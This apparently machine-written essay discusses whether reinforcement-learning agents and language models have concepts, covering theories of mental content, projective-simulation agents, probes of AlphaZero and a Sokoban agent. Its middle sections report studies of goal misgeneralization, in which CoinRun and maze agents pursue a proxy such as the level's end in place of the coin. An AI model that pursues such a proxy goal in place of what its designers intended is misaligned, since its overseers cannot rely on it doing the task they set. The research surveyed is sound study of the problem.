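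Agents trained this way have the same problem in recent tests. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games as ordinary program code and trained PPO agents on 15 of them. The agents did worse on most altered versions of the games, including some that were easier and some that only changed how characters looked. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some alterations are not fair tests because they change the goal or the best strategy. The rebuilt games' rules are much easier to change, so researchers could probably reverse the direction of a ship's fire. Space Invaders is not among the 15 games, and none of the 32 variations in the earlier study reversed the ship's fire.

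Language-model agents can change their approach between attempts without further training. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared them with college students in unfamiliar games whose rules the players had to discover. The best human player reached higher maximum scores than the models. After a disappointing attempt, people set a new personal best on the next one 33 per cent of the time, and the agents 22 per cent. The agents more often repeated what had worked before, but they did better in games that needed long sequences of actions or precise calculation. These results concern learning new rules, so they don't directly show whether an agent can change one belief about a familiar game and keep the rest.

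### An agent that discovers mass, charge and size

Ried and colleagues took the opposite approach and built a simple agent to show that learning from reward can produce abstract concepts. The agent encounters 27 objects, identified only by number. On each turn it gets one object at random and predicts the outcome of one of six experiments, such as putting the object on a scale or moving it past a compass. Each experiment has three possible outcomes, so there are 18 possible predictions. Six of them are correct for any given object, so random guesses succeed a third of the time. The agent rewards itself when its prediction is right.

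Nobody tells the agent that the objects differ in mass, electric charge and size. Each hidden variable has three possible values, and there is one object for every combination. Mass determines what happens when an object is put on the scale or hit. Charge determines how it affects the compass and how it behaves near another charge. Size determines what happens when it is grasped or put in water.

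The agent's memory is a network of "clips" joined by weighted links, a design called *projective simulation*. To make a prediction, the agent takes a random walk from the clip for the object to the clip for a prediction. The probability of stepping from clip i to clip j is

P(j | i) = h_ij / Σ_k h_ik

where h_ij is the weight of the link between them and the sum runs over all the links out of clip i. Every weight starts at 1. A correct prediction strengthens the links that led to it, and all the weights gradually decay back towards 1. If one of nine links has a weight of 92 and the other eight have a weight of 1, the agent takes the strong link 92 per cent of the time.

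In the simplest version, the object clips link directly to the prediction clips. Ried and colleagues added a layer of nine clips between them, which they call labels, and every walk has to pass through one. The labels have no meaning at the start. Once the agent strongly favours one prediction for an experiment, it gets "bored" with that experiment and has to try another. Without this rule, it could earn every reward by learning a single correct prediction for each object.

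Ried and colleagues decide whether the agent has identified a variable by looking for a set of labels such that each object links strongly to exactly one label in the set. Suppose that in an ideal agent, object 14 leads to the labels for "heavy", "negative" and "small" with a probability of one third each. The set of labels for light, medium and heavy passes the test because every object has exactly one mass. The set {heavy, negative, small} fails because object 14 links to all three labels, while a light, positive, large object links to none.

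Real agents are less tidy, so the researchers measure how close each set comes, using two ratios for each object:

- *Exhaustiveness:* the probability of the strongest link to a label inside the set, divided by that of the strongest link to a label outside it. A ratio well below 1 means that the set has no good label for the object.
- *Exclusiveness:* the probability of the strongest link to a label inside the set, divided by that of the second strongest inside it. A ratio near 1 means that two labels in the set compete for the object.

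They then take a weighted average of the log ratios over all the objects. As a separate check, they work backwards from the predictions. If the same labels lead to the outcomes of two experiments, the experiments probably test the same variable.

The agents learned to predict correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. In 20 agents, the check based on predictions found an average of 3.00 variables, with 2.05 experiments for each. The two methods gave 3.03 and 2.73 values per variable, close to the true number of 3. The agents used about 7.65 distinct labels on average, while a perfect solution would use nine, so many agents had not separated every value cleanly.

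The labels also helped with new cases. Ried and colleagues left one pairing of an object with an experiment out of training and then tested the agent on it. Agents with the middle layer were right 69 per cent of the time, with a spread of 25 percentage points, while those without it could only guess. An agent that has never weighed object 14 can learn from hitting it that it belongs under "heavy", and from other objects that "heavy" goes with a high reading on the scale. This ability took much more training. Agents without the layer learned to predict well in about 10,000 turns, while those with it were trained for five million.

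The label "heavy" covers nine objects that share the correct predictions for two experiments, and each object falls under three labels. Grouping the objects by value would not produce these labels. A correct prediction always earns the same reward, so all 27 objects have the same V and would form a single group. Grouping by Q would keep all 27 apart, because no two objects have the same six correct predictions. An agent can therefore learn from reward to group things in overlapping ways, which recombination requires.

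However, its designers helped it a great deal. They set the number of labels to the total number of values the hidden variables could take, and made each experiment depend on only one variable. In preliminary tests, fewer labels made abstraction much harder, while more labels slowed learning only slightly.

Ried and colleagues claim only that the agent partly satisfies Evans's condition. They compare the agent's use of each label for several objects to the limited recombination that Carruthers accepts. But Evans's condition also covers false thoughts. Someone who can think that object 14 is heavy and that object 15 is light must also be able to think that object 14 is light. The agent has a weak link from object 14 to "light" and will occasionally follow it, but it does so in error and cannot consider the thought that object 14 is light and reject it.

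The agent also can't combine two labels. Only one clip is active at a time, so it never represents an object as both heavy and negative. If heavy objects tended to be small, the agent couldn't use that fact. Ried and colleagues leave such correlations between variables to future work. The agent also fails Camp's condition of stimulus independence, because every walk starts from an object it has just received.

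### Do language models have what concepts connect?

Language models can combine words in far more ways than this agent can combine labels. But in *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's book, Fisher argues that language models still lack something essential to human concepts. Someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can picture it there, imagine the sound of the bees and recall that it grows well in sunny places. The concept of lavender brings this information together. Language models can't see, smell or pick lavender, so Fisher thinks they can't simulate doing so and therefore fail the test of "plug-and-playability". She leaves open whether they can reason abstractly.

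Fisher also doubts that models store knowledge about lavender, since they generate each reply afresh from statistical patterns in text. This objection is weak because a network can store what it has learned in its weights and still calculate each answer afresh, as DQN does with Space Invaders. The point about the senses is stronger, but it applies best to models trained only on text, and developers can add images, video or a robot's controls.

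A reader of Fisher's commentary, Navneet Chopra, suggests that concepts can be "thin" or "thick". Someone who has never been near the coast has a thin concept of the sea, while a fisherman has a thick one. Chopra doesn't think language models understand anything, but the example counts against Fisher's test. If a person can have the concept of the sea without having seen, heard or sailed on it, missing some kinds of experience makes a concept thinner but doesn't rule it out. But the inland person can still imagine a large lake, so the example doesn't settle whether a system with no senses at all could have the concept.

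In his reply, Shea agrees that current models can't run the same kind of simulations as people, but doesn't conclude that they lack concepts. He points out that a model may learn from text which colours resemble one another. It might then have a special-purpose representation of colour in which it could run simulations. He also says it isn't clear whether language models have evaluative representations. The value axis that Jiang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B is some evidence that they do, but it doesn't show that the model's representation of lavender, for instance, can draw on that axis in deliberation.

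Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. A demanding definition would require everything he thinks human deliberation involves, including working memory, control of attention and a shared mental space for combining different kinds of information. A narrow one might require only the ability to combine representations for any purpose. Under the narrow definition, young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would have concepts, but they would not necessarily be able to think things through as people do. Shea recommends stating which abilities the term covers and what those abilities explain. He can therefore say that language models differ deeply from people without making plug-and-play a condition for having concepts.

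*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk on cognitive science, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. It also suggests that these patterns point to features of human thought that earlier research largely overlooked and that may be essential to concepts. On Shea's approach, researchers would still have to specify each ability that models lack and test what it explains before making it a condition for having concepts.

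## What a value-trained representation is about

An agent's representations could combine freely even if none of them were about invaders. Suppose the Space Invaders network has a unit that is active whenever an invader is directly above the gun. The unit could mean "invader above" or "points soon", and the two always went together in training, as the hospital robot's charger and its reward did. If the designers then made invaders worth no points and the unit still became active when one passed overhead, it would be correct if it meant "invader above" but mistaken if it meant "points soon".

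Which of these is right depends on what gives a representation its content. The table shows how three theories of content apply to the unit, along with the view that having a concept is having an ability.

| View | The unit is about invaders if | The agent makes a mistake if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | invaders reliably make it active | something else makes it active |
| Teleological | training preserved it because it tracked invaders | it is active when no invader is there |
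| Inferential | the agent uses it to draw conclusions that hold for invaders | it leads the agent to a false conclusion |
| Ability | it helps the agent pick out invaders in varied situations | the agent misses an invader it could normally pick out |

### The coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated two such contents in a trained agent. In the game they used, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. They trained a PPO agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right beside a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

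In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did better only because it was good at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

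The agent has two parts on top of a shared network: an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of each state. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

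Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs that such an agent represents the coin at all. They let it ask an expert agent for help when it was uncertain. It asked most often at the far wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. They also trained two helper programs to decide when the expert should take over. One was given the screen and called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other was given only the agent's internal activity and called the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, usually near ledges.

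Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't seem to represent the coin. This evidence is indirect because the helper learned only what improved its own results. An earlier layer might still represent the coin.

Small changes in training make a large difference to the agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that, in other simple environments, it helps to train the agent on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score.

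### Coin, wall or neither

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010) explains that, on a causal theory, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The end of the level causes the critic to give a high estimate whether or not a coin is there, so on this theory the estimate is about the end of the level, or perhaps the wall. The critic therefore makes no mistake when it gives a high value to a wall with no coin. A causal theory also has trouble explaining how the estimate could mean "points soon", because future points can't cause present activity.

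Causal theories, which hold that a thought is about whatever causes it, have a general problem with mistakes. If distant foxes sometimes make someone think of a dog, the thought would be about "a dog or a distant fox" and would never be wrong. Fodor's solution was that the thought is about dogs if foxes cause it only because dogs do, and not the other way round. This does not support reading the critic's representation as "coin". The network learned to respond to the wall only because the coin was beside it, but Fodor's condition concerns the causal links that exist now, not how they arose. The trained critic has no measurable link to the coin on which its link to the wall could depend.

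Teleological theories do take history into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they derive a representation's content from the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A system's function is usually what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. Training can count as such a process because it adjusts the weights in directions that improve the agent's results.

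But the coin, the wall and the 10 points always came together in training, so the training history alone doesn't show which of them the representation is about. Biologists face the same difficulty. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* mentions neurons whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, and notes that people are reluctant to accept that the content is indeterminate.

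Some teleological theorists look at what the producing system responds to, which here would be the wall. Others ask what had to be true for the representation to be useful. Running right earned points only because the coin was there, so on this view the actor's state is about the coin and is mistaken when the coin is elsewhere. This is the best argument for "coin", though it supports "10 points" just as well. For the critic, the same reasoning supports "points soon". The training program used the critic's estimates to judge whether actions had turned out better than expected. The estimates had to match the reward to be useful for this, so a high estimate beside an empty wall is a mistake.

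On an inferential theory, a representation's content depends on what the agent concludes or does as a result of it. Someone who wanted a coin and saw it behind them would turn back. The CoinRun agent doesn't turn back for the coin, and it doesn't stop at the end of the level if it can run through the wall. The actor's state functions more like "keep going right", so neither "coin" nor "end of the level" seems to be its content.

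*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) turns a related idea into a test of intention, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would change its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the standard agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, so it passes the test.

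Inferential theories must also explain which inferences matter, because no two people draw exactly the same inferences. Pesonen responds by giving up the idea that content requires fixed reference. A representation only has to support useful inferences for a particular user and purpose, as a pepper mill can stand for the city of Kaunas in an improvised map of Lithuania. By this standard, the CoinRun agent's state was adequate for the designers' purpose of getting coins only until the coin moved, but it is as good as ever for reaching the end of the level, so we still have to decide whose purpose counts.

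If having a concept is an ability, the standard agent lacks the concept of a coin because it can't pick out coins in new places, while the agent trained with varied positions has at least part of that ability. This fits the experiments well, but it is less clear what counts as a mistake. If an agent misses one coin in ten, it may have the ability and sometimes fail to use it, or it may have a narrower ability that never covered those coins.

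### Stronger evidence of content

A maze agent more plausibly represents its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese that was always in the top right of the maze during training, and when the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner anyway. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer track the cheese's location.

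They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a place with no cheese.

We can reasonably describe such an agent as misrepresenting where the cheese is, because the channels normally respond to the cheese and the agent uses them to find it. It also makes sense that training produced these channels, since the cheese moved around within a five-by-five region, whereas in CoinRun the agent could find the coin without looking for it.

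Even when an agent clearly responds to an object, it may be unclear which feature of the object matters. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem (89 per cent of 102 trials), which suggests that it had learned "yellow" rather than "line". But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that such choices correlated with agents' preferences between green and red lines. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent could detect the goal using either colour channel. Its state might therefore be about green light.

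Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences in 108 agents, each trained to reach one or two kinds of coloured shape. They gave every agent a choice between two objects in 276 pairings. For 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, one score per object was enough to predict which object an agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. It is therefore useful to describe an agent as preferring crosses, for instance, but an agent that had learned to look for diagonal edges might have the same preference.

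### Do concepts describe while values evaluate?

So far we have treated what a state describes as separate from what the agent values. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that the two are not fully separate in people, because our values lie partly in how we divide up possibilities.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she might eat something different if she asked "spicy or not?" instead. In Aronowitz's view, Masha is ambivalent because she has rejected her old values but still partly holds them in the way she divides her options.

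The argument has four steps:

1. The way people divide up possibilities contains information about values that we can't derive from their current rewards.
2. This information has understandable causes, such as past commitments, culture and language.
3. If the divisions merely reflected current rewards, we could derive them from those rewards and the person's circumstances.
4. The best explanation is therefore that the divisions are part of what it is to value something.

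Aronowitz accepts that in some artificial agents, divisions merely reflect reward. Suppose an engineer designs agents for a hedge maze and gives each one the representation that best balances the quality of its plans against the computation they require. An agent that trims hedges needs to represent their height, while one that only has to get out can use a floor plan. Someone who saw the representations could guess which agent had which goal, but the reward came first and fully explains them. The groupings DQN learns are similar because they come largely from the reward.

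An agent whose reward has changed is more like Masha. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then another, and after the second stage the agents were often still drawn to features of the original goal, so their current reward doesn't fully explain their behaviour. But their old preference shows up directly in their choices, whereas Masha's old values survive in the questions she asks.

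The evidence for the first step is weaker than the example suggests. Aronowitz cites research in which French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction, probably because their languages describe motion differently. This shows that people's divisions have sources besides reward, but not that the divisions contain values. She acknowledges knowing of no study that tests whether past values survive in present divisions.

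Another problem with inferring values from divisions is that a division can show what matters to an agent without showing whether the agent is for or against it. Aronowitz describes Zaid, who picks up bird-related distinctions from a brother who knows all about birds. She thinks this gives Zaid a reason to start caring about birds. But a hunter and a conservationist need many of the same distinctions, so Zaid might have learned them from a brother who shoots birds. The same problem arises in the mathematics of state abstraction. If we reversed the sign of every reward in the forager's world, the model rule would produce the same groups, because the rule only checks whether rewards are equal.

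Aronowitz also distinguishes the concepts people have from the divisions they use. Someone can have the concept of the sport jai alai and never consider whether to play it. So concepts can still be descriptive even if values influence which ones we use when deciding. An agent like the one in CoinRun may not have unused concepts, since a distinction that made no difference to its reward may be missing from its network.

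### Describing and directing at once

As *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* explains, a descriptive representation should match the world, while a directive one should lead its user to make the world match it. Some representations may do both. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", the sentence ends the meeting and also describes it as over. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) thinks human intentions are probably similar, because they direct what we do and describe a future we can plan around. She holds that the most primitive mental representations are also both descriptive and directive.

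This fits model-free agents well. A high action value for "right" both predicts reward and sends the agent right. The CoinRun actor's state might similarly mean "the coin is to the right, so go right". If the coin were moved elsewhere, the state would be wrong about the coin's location but would still send the agent right.

The actor cannot use the description without the direction. A nurse who knows where the charger is can fetch it, avoid its cable or tell a colleague where to look. Millikan argues that a purely descriptive representation is useful only to a creature that can combine it with its goals. An agent that can't do this may represent something about the world without having a concept it can use for different purposes.

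Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that adding Millikan's proposal to the core of teleological theories implies that every representation both describes and directs, so the proposal would no longer distinguish simple representations from sophisticated ones. One reply is that the reasons for proposing pushmi-pullyu representations don't depend on any particular theory of content. Either way, we can test whether an agent can use the same information for different goals.

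### The denial that there is any content

Radical enactivists, such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, think much skilled action involves no content. They hold that someone who chases and grasps a swirling leaf directs these movements at the leaf without representing it.

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) reply that this may be true of a fly but is unlikely to be true of a person, who has to coordinate eyes, limbs and posture and prepare for what will happen next. They use reinforcement learning to show what the representations might be. A value estimate represents future reward, and a *forward model* represents the states that an action would lead to. Neither is like the cells in a frog's eye that respond to small dark moving dots. They conclude that the enactivists have attacked too narrow an idea of representation, in which representations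 report what the senses detect.

This is a good reply to the claim that representations must be like sense impressions, but it doesn't show that a game-playing agent represents invaders or coins. Rusanen and colleagues hold that forward models represent the simplified environment defined for the algorithm, not real hands and leaves. For a game-playing agent, that environment could include invaders, but DQN has no forward model. It has value estimates instead, which on this account represent expected reward.

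They also say that these representations succeed by maximising reward, not by being accurate. This is right about rewards themselves. Sugar is usually rewarding to a capuchin monkey and not to a cat, but neither animal is mistaken about sugar. But a value estimate can be wrong. In CoinRun, the critic gives a high value to the end of the level even when the agent will get no reward there.

An enactivist could answer that only the training program compares the estimate with the reward, so once training stops, nothing in the agent treats a wrong estimate as an error. This is a reasonable point about an agent with fixed weights, but it is less convincing for a model-based agent that detects an error in its prediction, corrects its model and makes a new plan.

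### Borrowing concepts through language

People have many concepts they couldn't have learned from their own experience alone. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who believes his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the belief is false, but it is still about arthritis because the patient relies on a word whose meaning experts help determine. This view is called *social externalism*.

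The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that machines could acquire human concepts in the same way. A medical chatbot has never had a rash, but its job may be to find out whether its users have one. It could share the human concept of a rash if it can combine its representations systematically and lets other speakers correct its use of words. For example, if it called a drawing in marker pen a "tattoo" and a user corrected it, it would change how it uses the word. Butlin denied that GPT-3, an early language model, could share human concepts, because its only function was to continue text. That reason doesn't clearly apply to current models, which developers also train to carry out tasks.

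An agent that has only played games meets part of Butlin's standard, because its designers gave it a job that concerns coins or invaders. Butlin suggests inferring what a system represents from the information it would need to do its job, though he accepts that such inferences are uncertain. They can fail in a case like CoinRun, where the agent's job was to get the coin, but in training it did so reliably without needing any information about the coin.

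The agent also has no words for anyone to correct. Reward is a kind of correction, but 10 points for touching a coin beside a wall could be for either the coin or the wall. Armstrong and colleagues addressed this ambiguity with a system developed by their company. The system explored some altered levels without reward and produced two hypotheses, one that the reward was for the coin and the other that it was for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis. After further training on the coin hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels.

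The person's choice settled only one question that the rewards had left open, much as a speaker might explain what a word refers to. If the next level contained a coin-shaped button, the agent couldn't ask whether it counted as a coin. To borrow the concept from people, the agent would have to learn to use a word for coins and let people correct its use of the word in new cases.

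## Particular concepts found inside trained agents

An agent can keep track of coins without having a word for them. To check whether it does, researchers can choose a property in advance, such as "the coin is to the left", and look for it in the network's activity. If they map a whole layer instead, they have to work out afterwards what the members of each cluster have in common.

### How to look for a single concept

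Suppose that researchers want to know whether the hospital robot's network represents that a charger is next door. They would go through five steps:

1. They label many situations according to whether a charger is next door.
2. They run the network on each situation and record the activity z in a hidden layer.
3. They train a *linear probe*, which calculates w · z + b. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the result matches the labels as well as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. They then test the probe on new situations.
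4. They train similar probes on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network. If these do just as well, the robot's training has not made the property any easier to read. A probe trained on random labels shows whether the method can find patterns that aren't there.
5. They change the activity, for example by adding w to it, and check whether the robot's behaviour changes as predicted. A robot that gets ready to dock whenever a charger is next door should now do so in the storeroom.

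The first four steps can show that information is present in a form that is easy to read. All of a layer's information about the situation comes from the input, but the network can make it easier to read, just as unscrambling the pixels of a photograph makes a face recognisable. A good probe score means that the network has done some of this processing.

The fifth step tests whether the agent uses the information. An agent that does may still be unable to use it for a new purpose. For example, the hospital might want the robot to stay away from chargers during a fire. A network could represent nearby chargers and use that representation to dock, but be unable to use it to avoid them.

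The early steps can mislead, as research on language models shows. A probe can do well just by memorising which word is which, according to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), so researchers check whether it does as well when each word has a random label. The paper also describes how Elazar and colleagues, instead of adding activity, removed the direction a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

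### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search through possible continuations uses these outputs to choose a move. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of these self-play games, without using any human games.

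In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network nevertheless came to represent concepts that human players use. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions for qualities such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They also wrote 116 concepts of their own.

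For each concept, they used up to 100,000 positions from human games to train separate probes on the network's 20 layers at many points in its training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised large weights to stop the probes from fitting accidental patterns. A probe scores 1 if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

Probes scored poorly on many concepts until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, scores rose quickly over the early layers and usually levelled off by the tenth. In a longer version of the paper, which McGrath and colleagues released in 2021, the score for Stockfish's overall evaluation after ten layers was above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards. Scores were low for the raw input and the untrained network, so the probes were not just calculating the concepts themselves.

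Different concepts were easiest to read in different layers of the network. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move became steadily easier to read in later layers, which suggests that the network computes some consequences of the opponent's replies. Stockfish's score for threats was easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read later on. The network may use this information and then discard it, or encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. A map of only the last hidden layer, like the one DeepMind made for Space Invaders, could miss such a concept. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard to read in every layer.

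McGrath and colleagues also tested how well these concepts predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result. Material, the worth of the pieces on each side, began to predict the estimate after 2,000 training steps. King safety and mobility became important only at around 32,000. When the researchers predicted the estimate from piece counts alone, the weight of each piece settled near the value that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

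The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between different versions of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 training steps had only a crude understanding of material, while the one at 32,000 had a solid grasp of it. The later version won all 100 games between them. Because Kramnik's expert judgement agreed with the probes, it is less likely that the probes had found something irrelevant to how AlphaZero plays.

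Still, as the researchers acknowledge, such probes show only correlation. The network may represent something that usually accompanies the human concept. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, one result suggests that the network represents something similar but not the same. The probe's largest errors included 12 positions in which it rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, while AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account directly.

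An intervention could help, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. Suppose a queen is shielding its king from attack. Moving the queen to safety also puts the king in check. Researchers could change the network's activity instead of the position, but this might produce a combination of activity that never occurs in play and make the later layers malfunction.

It is also unclear how far such concepts extend to unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that probes for human concepts in another chess network were 80 to 85 per cent accurate in early layers and 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 per cent in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. The paper's conclusion that the network matches patterns without understanding concepts is too strong, because the probes kept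 most of their accuracy, and a probe can fail on unusual positions even if the network is still computing the concept. But the drop is a good reason not to assume that a probe has found a general idea like "control the centre".

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't already have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity.

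Instead of human labels, the researchers used the lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose and rejected in a given position. They looked for a direction v along which the network's activity was higher at each step of the chosen line than at the same step of a rejected one. For example, the chosen line might move a player's pieces to better squares, while the rejected line leaves them where they are. They also accepted directions along which activity was lower in the chosen line, since a plan can aim to prevent something. Among the directions that qualified, they preferred those with few and small weights.

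They started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find concepts the program had learned late. They then applied two filters.

The first was whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions involving the concept. It practised on some of these positions and was tested on others. Students improved much more from this practice than from practising on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Some reached a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. Requiring the student to start with little knowledge of the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

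The second filter was for novelty. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. The test is objective, but it measures novelty against the games people have played, so an idea that grandmasters know but avoid as unsound would also count as new.

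Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
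| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero would first use the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreat it to that square. The pawn move weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plans to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called this idea "not natural", but improved from zero to two out of four on this concept.

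These results show that some of what AlphaZero learned can help people choose the moves it would choose. They are weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together, and they may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely to affect players at this level. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped show whether the grandmasters learned the concepts. The experiments with student networks included this kind of comparison, so their evidence is stronger on this point.

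It is also hard to say what the concepts are. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop and pawn puzzles as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, but they admit that it isn't obvious what makes the examples a single concept. They call the puzzles "prototypes", though psychologists would call them exemplars. Someone can learn a category from exemplars without being able to explain it, so the lack of a clear description leaves the concept's content uncertain but doesn't show that there is no concept.

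### Plans in a model-free agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used interventions as well as probes. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets in a walled eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Good play therefore requires some way of taking later moves into account.

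The agent is model-free, but unlike DQN, it has a memory that carries over from one move to the next. It updates this memory three times before each move. In each of its three layers, the memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The agent is given the contents of each square as input, so it doesn't have to find the boxes in an image.

Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts, each of which assigns a label to every square:

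- *Agent approach direction:* the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- *Box push direction:* the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

The labels came from letting the agent finish each puzzle and recording what it did. A probe then predicted the labels for a square from only the 32 numbers for that square. It did far better than probes given the raw contents of the square, either alone or with those of the neighbouring squares.

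The predicted directions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the agent extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes it starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the routes in its memory better predicted what it would eventually do.

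The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They designed puzzles with a short and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory for squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the memory for the start of the long route. They tried this on 200 puzzles about the agent's own path and 200 about a box's path. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

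| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: probe | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

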